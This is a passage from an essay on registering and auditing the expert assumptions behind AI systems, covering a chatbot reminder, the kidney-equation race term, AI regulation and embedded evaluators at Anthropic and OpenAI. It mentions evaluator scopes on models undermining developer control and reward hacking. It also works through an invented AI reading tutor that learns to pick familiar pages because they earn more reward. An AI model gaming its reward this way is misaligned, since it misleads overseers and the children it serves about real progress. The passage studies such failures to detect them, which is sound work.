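| Reopen if | Users who get the reminder seek help less often than the comparison group by 10 or more per 1,000; or a good outside trial favours either theory; or the company offers the chatbot to children |
| Who watches | The head of clinical safety, who does not report to the product team, every quarter |
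| Comparison group | A random share of users who get a reminder only if they ask |
| Expires | After 12 months, unless someone renews it with reasons |

Without the comparison group, the company would soon have data on only one design and could no longer tell whether that design was a mistake. The expiry date is there in case nobody collects the evidence that would have reopened the decision.

The reopening condition also needs a calculation of how often chance alone would trigger it. If 20% of users seek help, each group has 1,000 people and the reminder has no effect, the reminder group will still show at least 10 fewer help-seekers per 1,000 in about 29% of quarters. The watcher would soon start to ignore the alarms. With about 8,700 people in each group, the false alarm rate falls to 5%, though a true drop of exactly 10 per 1,000 would trigger the condition only half the time.

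People can also disagree about whether a condition has been met. For its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, saw a private version of Anthropic's August 2026 report. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models in use in mid-July was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the early warning threshold that Anthropic had set for itself. A condition stated as a measurement leaves less room for such disputes, and someone other than the person who made the original decision should judge whether it has been met.

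### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act comes closest to requiring an assumption register. Article 10(2)(d) requires providers of high-risk systems to formulate their assumptions about the data, particularly about "the information that the data are supposed to measure and represent". For the patient-ranking tool, that would have meant writing down the assumption that spending represents health need. Annex IV requires the technical documentation to include what the system optimises for and the main design choices, with their rationale and assumptions.

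These duties do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as hiring and education, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). Once the duties apply, providers will have to show the documentation to regulators but not to the public, and neither provision requires them to name rival theories or say what would change their minds.

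Under a 2016 American law, some clinical software does not count as a medical device if clinicians can independently review the basis for its advice. The Food and Drug Administration relaxed parts of its guidance on this exemption in January 2026, but still recommends that developers describe the algorithm's logic, data and limitations in plain language. A doctor who reads that a score predicts cost would still have to notice that cost is a poor measure of need.

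Federal certification rules for health record software went further, requiring vendors from January 2025 to disclose 31 facts about the predictive tools they supply, including the tools' intended use, their training data and how the vendor validated them. In December 2025 the office in charge proposed scrapping this requirement, so vendors should check whether it still applies before planning around it. A separate anti-discrimination rule gave hospitals and insurers until May 2025 to begin making reasonable efforts to identify decision tools that use inputs such as race, sex or age. This rule would have drawn attention to the patient-ranking tool's use of age and sex, but not to its spending label.

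The National Institute of Standards and Technology's *AI Risk Management Framework* (2023) lists "construct validation" among the things organisations should document. This is the right problem to address, but the framework is voluntary and doesn't prescribe a test.

New York City's hiring law, Local Law 144, is mandatory but doesn't cover the theory behind a hiring tool. Employers who use automated tools to screen applicants must have an independent auditor calculate how often the tool selects applicants of each sex and ethnic group. If it selects 40% of men and 32% of women, the impact ratio for women is 0.32/0.40 = 0.80. The employer must publish the ratios, but the law sets no minimum. A tool that picked applicants by lottery would score well, with ratios near 1. Enforcement has also been weak. In December 2025 the state comptroller reported that the city had found one violation among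 32 companies, while the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 possible violations among the same companies.

### The race term in the kidney equation

Doctors judge kidney function by the glomerular filtration rate (GFR), the volume of blood that the kidneys filter per minute. Measuring it directly takes hours, so laboratories estimate it from creatinine, a waste product of muscle that healthy kidneys remove from the blood. In 1999 Andrew Levey and colleagues published an equation based on 1,628 patients with kidney disease, about 12% of them Black. The Black patients had a higher measured GFR on average than other patients of the same age, sex and creatinine level, so the researchers multiplied Black patients' estimates by 1.18. They suggested that Black people have more muscle on average and therefore produce more creatinine. A 2009 equation, based on a larger group, lowered the multiplier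 to 1.159.

The correlation and the explanation are separate theories. In 2021 Chi-yuan Hsu and colleagues tested the explanation in about 1,250 people with kidney disease whose filtration had been measured directly. Differences in body composition and creatinine excretion did not explain the gap. An estimate based on cystatin C, a protein that depends less on muscle, was about as accurate without a race term.

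The multiplier affected treatment. American patients who are not yet on dialysis start accumulating waiting time for a transplant when their estimated GFR falls to 20. A Black patient whose creatinine would otherwise give an estimate of 18 was assigned

18 × 1.159 = 20.9

and had to wait until the kidneys got worse. Salman Ahmed and colleagues (2021) examined the records of 2,225 Black patients in a Boston health system. Without the multiplier, a third would have moved to a more severe stage of disease, and 64 would have crossed the threshold of 20. None of the 64 had been referred, evaluated or listed for a transplant.

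Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston dropped the multiplier in 2017, and medical students elsewhere campaigned for its removal. Defenders replied that removing it would make the estimates less accurate. Neil Powe, a physician who had warned that removing it could cause unintended harm, then co-chaired the task force that two American kidney organisations set up in 2020 to resolve the dispute. The task force considered 26 approaches and, in September 2021, recommended a new equation that Lesley Inker, Levey and colleagues had refitted without race. It also recommended wider use of cystatin C.

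Inker and colleagues tested the alternatives on 4,050 people with measured GFR. A positive error means the equation overestimated kidney function.

| Equation | Median error, Black participants | Median error, other participants | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2009, with the race term | +3.7 | +0.5 | 3.2 |
| 2009, race term deleted | −7.1 | +0.5 | 7.6 |
| 2021, refitted without race | −3.6 | +3.9 | 7.5 |

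The defenders were right that deletion alone would make the estimates for Black patients worse. The refitted equation is about as far off for Black patients as the old one, but in the opposite direction, and it is further off for everyone else. So the change mainly affected who was at risk of late treatment, without making the creatinine estimate more accurate. The case for it depends on the judgment that doctors should not adjust one group's results for a reason nobody could confirm. Adding cystatin C improves accuracy and narrows the gap, but the test costs more, and smoking, inflammation and some drugs affect its results.

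The transplant network then corrected its waiting list. It banned race-based estimates in July 2022, and from January 2023 it gave hospitals a year to find Black patients whom the multiplier had delayed and to backdate their waiting time. By mid-March 2024, more than 14,300 patients had gained an average of two years of waiting time, according to network figures reported by the Associated Press. The correction could not help people who had never got onto the list. It also moved other patients down the list, because the number of donated kidneys did not change.

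After Stanford's health system adopted the new equation, researchers found no change in how often patients were referred to or saw kidney specialists. Morgan Casal and colleagues warned in 2021 that removing race could lower estimates of Black cancer patients' kidney function, which could reduce their doses or exclude them from some drugs. In Europe, the main objection is that the new equation misses disease in mostly White populations. Edouard Fu and colleagues calculated that it would lower the share of Stockholm adults classified as having moderate or worse kidney disease from 5.1% to 3.8%, and European kidney specialists advised against adopting it.

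A register would have needed at least two rows from the start, one for the correlation and one for the muscle theory. The second row could have listed evidence that would reopen the question, such as a study that measured muscle and filtration in the same people. The equation was in use for more than twenty years before that evidence changed national policy.

### Who should audit

The people who built a system know which targets they tried and abandoned, and why they set a constant to a particular value. They are also the most likely to believe the theory behind the system. Rules on auditors' independence mostly address problems other than shared belief. New York City disqualifies an auditor who helped to develop or use the tool, or who has a financial interest in the company. An auditor who qualifies may still have learned the same theory at the same university as the developers.

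It therefore makes sense to split the work. Insiders explain the choices but do not rate the theories. Rival schools, not the developer, nominate specialists to rate them. An outsider with no stake in the product runs the audit and has the right to publish the others' disagreements.

Some AI companies have begun to give outsiders internal access. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model miss problems that arise earlier in development. Such tests also miss problems with design assumptions, since developers choose their targets and rubrics long before release.

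On 15 October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a METR team. Anthropic selects evaluators for their expertise and independence, which includes holding no equity in the company. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices with much the same access as its own risk assessment teams. Anthropic cannot veto their findings, but it can require redactions within set categories and decides what falls within them.

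METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how far AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could disclose this, and it listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers can therefore judge how far to trust the conclusions, but specialists from a rival school would not be able to check them.

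Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, partly because Anthropic can revoke METR's access and partly because METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. Gyges compares this with accounting, where such ties would require an accountant to withdraw. In an audit of theories, the ties raise the further concern that friends in a small field tend to believe the same things. METR's disagreement with Anthropic over the warning threshold is some evidence of independent judgment.

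OpenAI followed on 16 November. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four assessors to examine alignment, safeguards and monitoring. Their terms vary.

| Assessor | What it examines | Some of the conditions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to undermine their developers' control, and whether anyone would detect it | Six people for four months |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and the monitoring of models | Sets its own priorities within the agreed run and access |
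| Transluce | How well OpenAI's tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking | Six weeks from early December; no payment; no publishing about internal-only models |
| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | Reports mainly to OpenAI's own researchers |

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised "employee-like access" in September. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that its access is not comparable. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the programme falls short of Altman's promise, and thinks Goodfire's part looks much like contract work. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), the safety researcher Sydney Von Arx criticises the narrow scopes and the lack of access to internal messages. OpenAI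 replied that no standards exist yet for such assessments, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to staff it has not approved in advance.

These scopes only partly cover design assumptions. Transluce's project examines construct validity by checking whether a test for deception measures deception. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) covers whether training rewards subversion, which is a question about the objective. But none of the published scopes covers specialists' theories about users, such as OpenAI's definition of unhealthy attachment to a chatbot or the clinical outlook behind its model answers.

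The terms would also have to change before an assessor could audit those theories. Under the terms Mowshowitz quotes, Apollo cannot publish what it learns from conversations with staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. That may be workable for a claim about a model's behaviour, which Apollo can test. But often only the person who chose a label remembers why, so an auditor of theories would need the right to publish that person's explanation, without their name if necessary.

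## One audit from start to finish: an AI reading tutor

An AI reading tutor listens to a child read aloud and chooses what the child should practise next. Its developers need a theory of how children learn to recognise printed words, a question specialists have argued about for decades. The research on reading described here is real, but the tutor audited after it and all the numbers about that tutor are invented.

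### Guessing words or sounding them out

In 1967 the psychologist Kenneth Goodman proposed that skilled readers rely on print as little as possible and predict most words. Teachers call the idea *three-cueing*, after the three kinds of hint a reader can use: meaning, grammar and letters. In *Three-Cueing and the Law*, Shanahan (2024) illustrates it with a sentence about a sailor lifting something. The meaning suggests things that sailors lift, the grammar requires a noun, and the letters "an" point to "anchor".

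Goodman's evidence came from reading errors, in which the wrong word often fit the sentence. Shanahan objects that such errors show only what people do when they fail to read a word. Eye-movement studies found that good readers look at all the letters, and other research found that children rely more on letters and less on context as they improve. Shanahan adds that in 60 years nobody has produced direct evidence that teaching three-cueing improves reading.

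Defenders reply that critics have mostly compared good readers with poor ones instead of testing programmes that teach several cues. *Fact checking the SoR* (SoR stands for "science of reading", the movement for evidence-based teaching) cites the Interactive Strategies Approach, which teaches children several ways to work out an unknown word. It reports that a range of readers did better with this approach than with phonics alone, and gradually came to rely more on letters. This evidence is about how to teach beginners, so it doesn't support Goodman's claim about skilled readers.

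### How strong the case for phonics is

*Systematic phonics* teaches the links between letters and sounds explicitly and in a planned order. In 2000 the National Reading Panel, a group of experts working for the US government, pooled 38 experiments and found that children taught this way scored 0.41 standard deviations higher on reading tests. The advantage was 0.60 for reading made-up words but 0.27 for comprehension. The overall advantage fell to 0.27 after four to twelve months.

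In *Reconsidering the Evidence That Systematic Phonics Is More Effective Than Alternative Methods*, Bowers (2020) argues that the panel made the wrong comparison. Some of its control groups were taught no phonics, while others were taught phonics as the need arose, as most schools already did. When Gregory Camilli and colleagues separated these groups, the advantage of systematic over occasional phonics was 0.12 and no longer statistically significant. Bowers wants schools to look at other methods, such as teaching from the start how spelling reflects meaning as well as sound, but he does not recommend a return to guessing.

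*Is Systematic Phonics More Effective Than Alternative Methods of Reading Instruction?* (Fletcher, 2021) summarises a reply that Fletcher wrote with two colleagues. They find consistently positive evidence for teaching phonics explicitly, with effects that last at least a year, but concede that there is little evidence for teaching it in any fixed order. They also reject three-cueing. In his answer, Bowers welcomes their agreement that some people have exaggerated the evidence for phonics. The two sides disagree about how much planning phonics needs, but neither doubts that children must learn what letters stand for.

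Pupils can improve at phonics without improving at comprehension. *Federal ‘Science of Reading’ Bill Advances* (Schwartz, 2026) reports that this happened under Reading First, a federal programme that spent $1 billion a year on research-based teaching.

### A success that reversed

Reading Recovery, which the researcher Marie Clay developed in New Zealand in the 1970s, gives struggling six-year-olds half an hour a day one-on-one with a trained teacher. The teacher keeps a "running record" of misread words and their likely causes, including which cues the child used. An AI tutor's error classifier does much the same job. The lessons also teach letters and sounds, so trials of the programme do not isolate the effect of three-cueing.

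*The Impacts of Reading Recovery at Scale* (Sirinides, Gray and May, 2018), a randomised trial with 6,888 pupils, found clear gains by the end of the lessons, both on Clay's own survey and on an outside test. The control group then took the programme too, so the trial could not measure later effects. *Long-Term Impacts of Reading Recovery through 3rd and 4th Grade* (May, Blakeney and colleagues, 2024) instead compared children whose early scores had just qualified them for a place with children who had just missed one. Two to three years later, those who had taken part scored 0.19 to 0.43 standard deviations lower on state tests, a gap of about half a grade to a full grade.

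The Reading Recovery Council of North America, which supports the programme, disputes this in *Revisiting the Recently Reported Longitudinal Study of Reading Recovery*, objecting that the control children were better readers to begin with. This objection is weak because the method allows for that difference and estimates the effect at the cut-off, where the two groups are most alike. Missing data is a more serious problem. Sparks (2022) reports in *Concerns Raised Over Reading Recovery’s Long-Term Effects* that the researchers could follow fewer than a quarter of the children into third grade and only 15% into fourth, though they found no difference between the children who dropped out of each group.

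The council also cites a London study of 293 children, *Reading intervention at age 6* (2022). At 16, the tutored children scored 0.52 standard deviations higher in their exams than similar children at other schools. But untutored struggling readers at the tutored children's schools also scored 0.37 standard deviations higher than the children at other schools, so much of the benefit may have come from the schools.

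Nobody knows why the American gains reversed. Sparks reports that Henry May, who worked on both American studies, suggests two possible reasons. The early skills may not help much with later comprehension, or schools may withdraw support from children who have improved. The follow-up is therefore weak evidence against three-cueing, but a good reason not to judge a reading programme by its first few months.

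### Laws and products

KBIA (2025) reported that at least 11 American states had banned three-cueing by the end of 2024. According to *Federal 'Science of Reading' Legislation Passes the House* (Schwartz, 2026), the House of Representatives passed a bill in September 2026 that would give the science of reading priority in some federal grants. The Reading League (2026), which campaigns for teaching based on this research, called the vote "a monumental step".

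The wording of these laws matters to developers. A committee version of the bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 7890* (2026), defines three-cueing as using context, pictures or grammar as "the primary basis for teaching word recognition". Ohio's ban covers any teaching based on "meaning, structure and syntax, and visual cues". Shanahan thinks three-cueing is a mistake but opposes the ban because, read literally, it also forbids teaching children to check whether a word they have sounded out makes sense.

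Companies that sell AI reading tools have publicly taken the side of phonics. Curriculum Associates tells teachers that recognising words is not a matter of approximation. Its speech tool accurately identifies what children say, but Education Week (2025) found no published studies of the tool's effect on reading. A rival product, Amira, has more evidence. Evidence for ESSA, which reviews research on school programmes, describes a trial in which 178 struggling readers used Amira or read silently. The Amira group scored 0.64 standard deviations higher. In a matched comparison of 15,424 younger pupils in Texas, the advantage was 0.26. Boston University's *Study of AI and Human Tutoring for Early Reading Development* is now comparing Amira with human tutors and ordinary lessons.

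Such trials also depend on children using the product. *Access is Not Enough* (2026) reports two trials in which nearly half of the children assigned to use an AI literacy platform on their own never did. A school can't learn from any of this evidence what the software does when a child misreads a word.

### The invented tutor

The tutor shows six-year-olds illustrated stories. Speech recognition software marks the words they misread, a classifier sorts the errors, and a program picks the next exercise. Training rewards that program for fluent reading, measured in words read correctly per minute on the child's next page.

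The company's website states that the tutor teaches phonics, but the auditor asks about single cases. The auditor plays the developers a recording in which a child reads "horse" where the text has "pony", and the tutor moves on without a correction. None of the developers can explain why. The reason is in the training labels. The company had paid retired teachers to classify 20,000 errors, and most of them had learned to ask first whether an error fits the story. This could easily happen at a real company, because about a third of American teachers still use "discredited" methods, according to KRDO's *Nearly 1 in 3 teachers still use ‘discredited’ reading methods* (2026).

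| The text has "pony" and the child reads | Original label and next step | Rival label and next step |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "horse" | Fits the story; go to the next page | Ignored the letters; sound out "pony" |
| "penny" | Breaks the story; guess a covered word from the picture | Misread one vowel; practise that vowel |

The original labels treat the child who ignored the letters as the better reader.

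The auditor enters six theories in the assumption register, with ratings from 0 (settled) to 4 (contradicted).

| Expert theory | Where it enters | Evidence | Rival | What depends on it | Rating |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Skilled readers recognise words mainly from context | Labels, through the teachers' training | Against: good readers look at all the letters | They read the letters and use context to check | The reason for ignoring "horse" | 4 |
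| A beginner whose error fits the story needs less help | Labels | For: some programmes that teach several cues do well. Against: poor readers rely most on context | A beginner who ignores the letters needs phonics | The choice of exercise after each error | 3 |
| If the software can't match a word, the child misread it | Features | Tested only on native English speakers | The software misheard | Every error the tutor records | 2 |
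| Children learn letter sounds in one fixed order | Prior on what each child knows | Little support for any fixed teaching order | The order varies | Which sound comes first | 2 |
| Phonics practice helps children read new words | Prior on how much each exercise helps | For: a gain of 0.60 on made-up words, though mostly with human teachers | Occasional phonics works as well | How often the tutor tries phonics | 1 |
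| A child who reads the next page fluently is reading better | Reward | For: good readers are fluent. Against: children memorise stories | The child remembers the page | Everything the program learns | 2 |

The first theory is the most doubtful, but rejecting it would only remove the justification for the second theory, which could still be true of beginners. So the auditor takes the second theory to a panel.

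### Two questions for both schools

The auditor invites 14 specialists and eight accept, four from each school. Of the six who refuse, five favour teaching several cues, and the auditor records this. The first question is:

> A company randomly assigns 2,000 six-year-olds who read below average to use one of two versions of its tutor for 15 minutes a day over 12 weeks. One version picks exercises by whether the child's error fits the story, and the other by which letters the child misread. Six months after the practice ends, an examiner shows each child 40 printed words that the tutor never used, without pictures. How many words will the average child in each group read correctly?

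The second question covers what the other school cares about. After reading a new story without pictures, how many of ten questions about it will the average child in each group answer correctly?

These are the invented final estimates of how much better the letter-based group will do, after a discussion and a second private round.

| | Four phonics specialists | Four specialists who favour several cues |
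| --- | --- | --- |
| Extra words read, out of 40 | +3, +4, +5, +6 | 0, +1, +2, +3 |
| Extra questions answered, out of 10 | 0, +0.3, +0.5, +0.6 | −0.6, −0.5, −0.4, −0.3 |

None of the experts expects the letter-based version to do worse on unfamiliar words. The schools of thought disagree about its effect on comprehension, which the company had not planned to measure. Because there are so few experts, the auditor does not weight them by their answers to seed questions, and reports each school of thought separately.

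### Rebuilding the tutor

A phonics specialist writes the rival labelling guide, and other teachers use it to relabel the same 20,000 recordings. The company then retrains the classifier and runs both tutors on 10,000 new errors.

The decision change rate is 52%, compared with 6% when the company retrains the original with a new random seed. The weakest quarter of readers make 4,500 of the errors, and their rate is 70%, so the labels change decisions most often for the children who most need help.

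Loosening the fixed order of letter sounds changes 7% of the exercises, only slightly more than changing the random seed does, so the auditor records the result and does not test that theory further. The speech software needs more attention. People who listen to the recordings find that it marked 3% of correctly read words as errors for native English speakers and 11% for children who speak another language at home.

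### The outcome, and a mistake the audit nearly makes

The company then runs the trial whose results the panel had forecast. It tests children on real but unfamiliar words and the comprehension questions, which both schools of thought accept as a fair measure. An early draft used made-up words, but a panellist objected that only phonics lessons prepare children for those. Illustrated stories would have favoured the other school.

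The auditor also excludes words that closely resemble the practised ones. Bowers describes two studies that tested children on words that shared a beginning or a rhyme with those they had practised, as "peak" does with "beak". These studies found very large effects, 1.12 and 1.80 standard deviations. The average effect in the other eight studies in that review was 0.16.

After 12 weeks, the product team's dashboard shows that children using the original tutor read 68 words correctly per minute, while those using the letter-based one read 60. The team wants to release the original, and the auditor starts drafting an entry that lowers the second theory's rating from 3 to 1.

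To fill in the evidence column, the auditor must state what was measured, and finds that it was the same fluency score the tutor is rewarded for. The register lists that score as an untested surrogate. In the logs, by week 12, 38% of the pages the original tutor chose came from stories the child had already read, compared with 14% for the letter-based tutor. The original tutor had learned to choose familiar pages because they earned more reward.

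The auditor asks 200 children from each group to read a new story without pictures. The original group now reads 39 words per minute and the letter-based group 43. When the auditor covers the text of a familiar story but leaves the pictures visible, children in the original group still recite about a third of the words.

Reading programmes taught by people run a similar risk. Each Reading Recovery lesson begins with familiar books, according to the University of Delaware's *An Efficacy Follow-Up Study of the Long-Term Effects of Reading Recovery*. Holliman and Hurry note in *The effects of Reading Recovery on children's literacy progress* that Reading Recovery's short-term effects are strongest on tests designed for the programme.

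Six months after the practice ends, examiners who don't know which tutor each child used test 820 children from each group.

| Invented result | Original | Letter-based | Difference (95% interval) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unfamiliar words, out of 40 | 18.6 | 21.4 | +2.8 (1.9 to 3.7) |
| Story questions, out of 10 | 6.0 | 5.9 | −0.1 (−0.3 to +0.1) |

The auditor changes the second theory's rating to 4 for this tutor. The trial did not show the comprehension gains that three of the phonics specialists predicted. It also did not show losses as large as most of the other school expected, but it can't rule out a loss of 0.3, the smallest that anyone in that school predicted.

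### Release, and when to reopen the decision

The company adopts the letter-based labels. After a child sounds out a word, the tutor still asks whether it makes sense in the sentence, a use of context that both schools accept. This should satisfy the definition in the House committee's bill, because context is no longer the primary basis for recognising a word. Ohio's broader wording could still cover this use of context, so the company takes legal advice before selling the tutor there.

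The program's reward also changes. It now depends only on accuracy on pages the child has never seen, and no longer on speed. Children who speak another language at home cannot enrol until the speech software improves.

Nobody has tested these changes together, so the company starts with 60 schools for one term and repeats both tests before selling more widely. The register entry reads:

| Field | Entry |
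| --- | --- |
| Decision | Letter-based labels, with context as a check |
| Rejected option | Original labels (2.8 fewer unfamiliar words read) |
| Dissent | Two panellists expect children to lose interest in stories; signed statements attached |
| Comparison group | 1,500 randomly chosen children who spend a third of each session discussing a story |
| Reopen if | The comparison group answers at least 0.2 more story questions than 1,500 children with the standard tutor; or an outside trial finds that practice with several cues helps children read unfamiliar words at least six months later; or the company wants to enrol older children |
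| Long-term check | State reading tests in third grade, with at least 70% of the trial's children traced |
| Who watches | A researcher outside the product team, every term |
| Expires | After 12 months, unless someone renews it with reasons |

If discussing stories makes no difference, the 0.2 condition will be met by chance about 1% of the time. If it raises scores by 0.3, the condition will be met about 87% of the time. The third-grade check is slow, but the company includes it because Reading Recovery's early gains had turned into losses by that age. When children enrol, the company asks their parents for permission to obtain the third-grade scores, because it would be unable to trace most of the families two years later.
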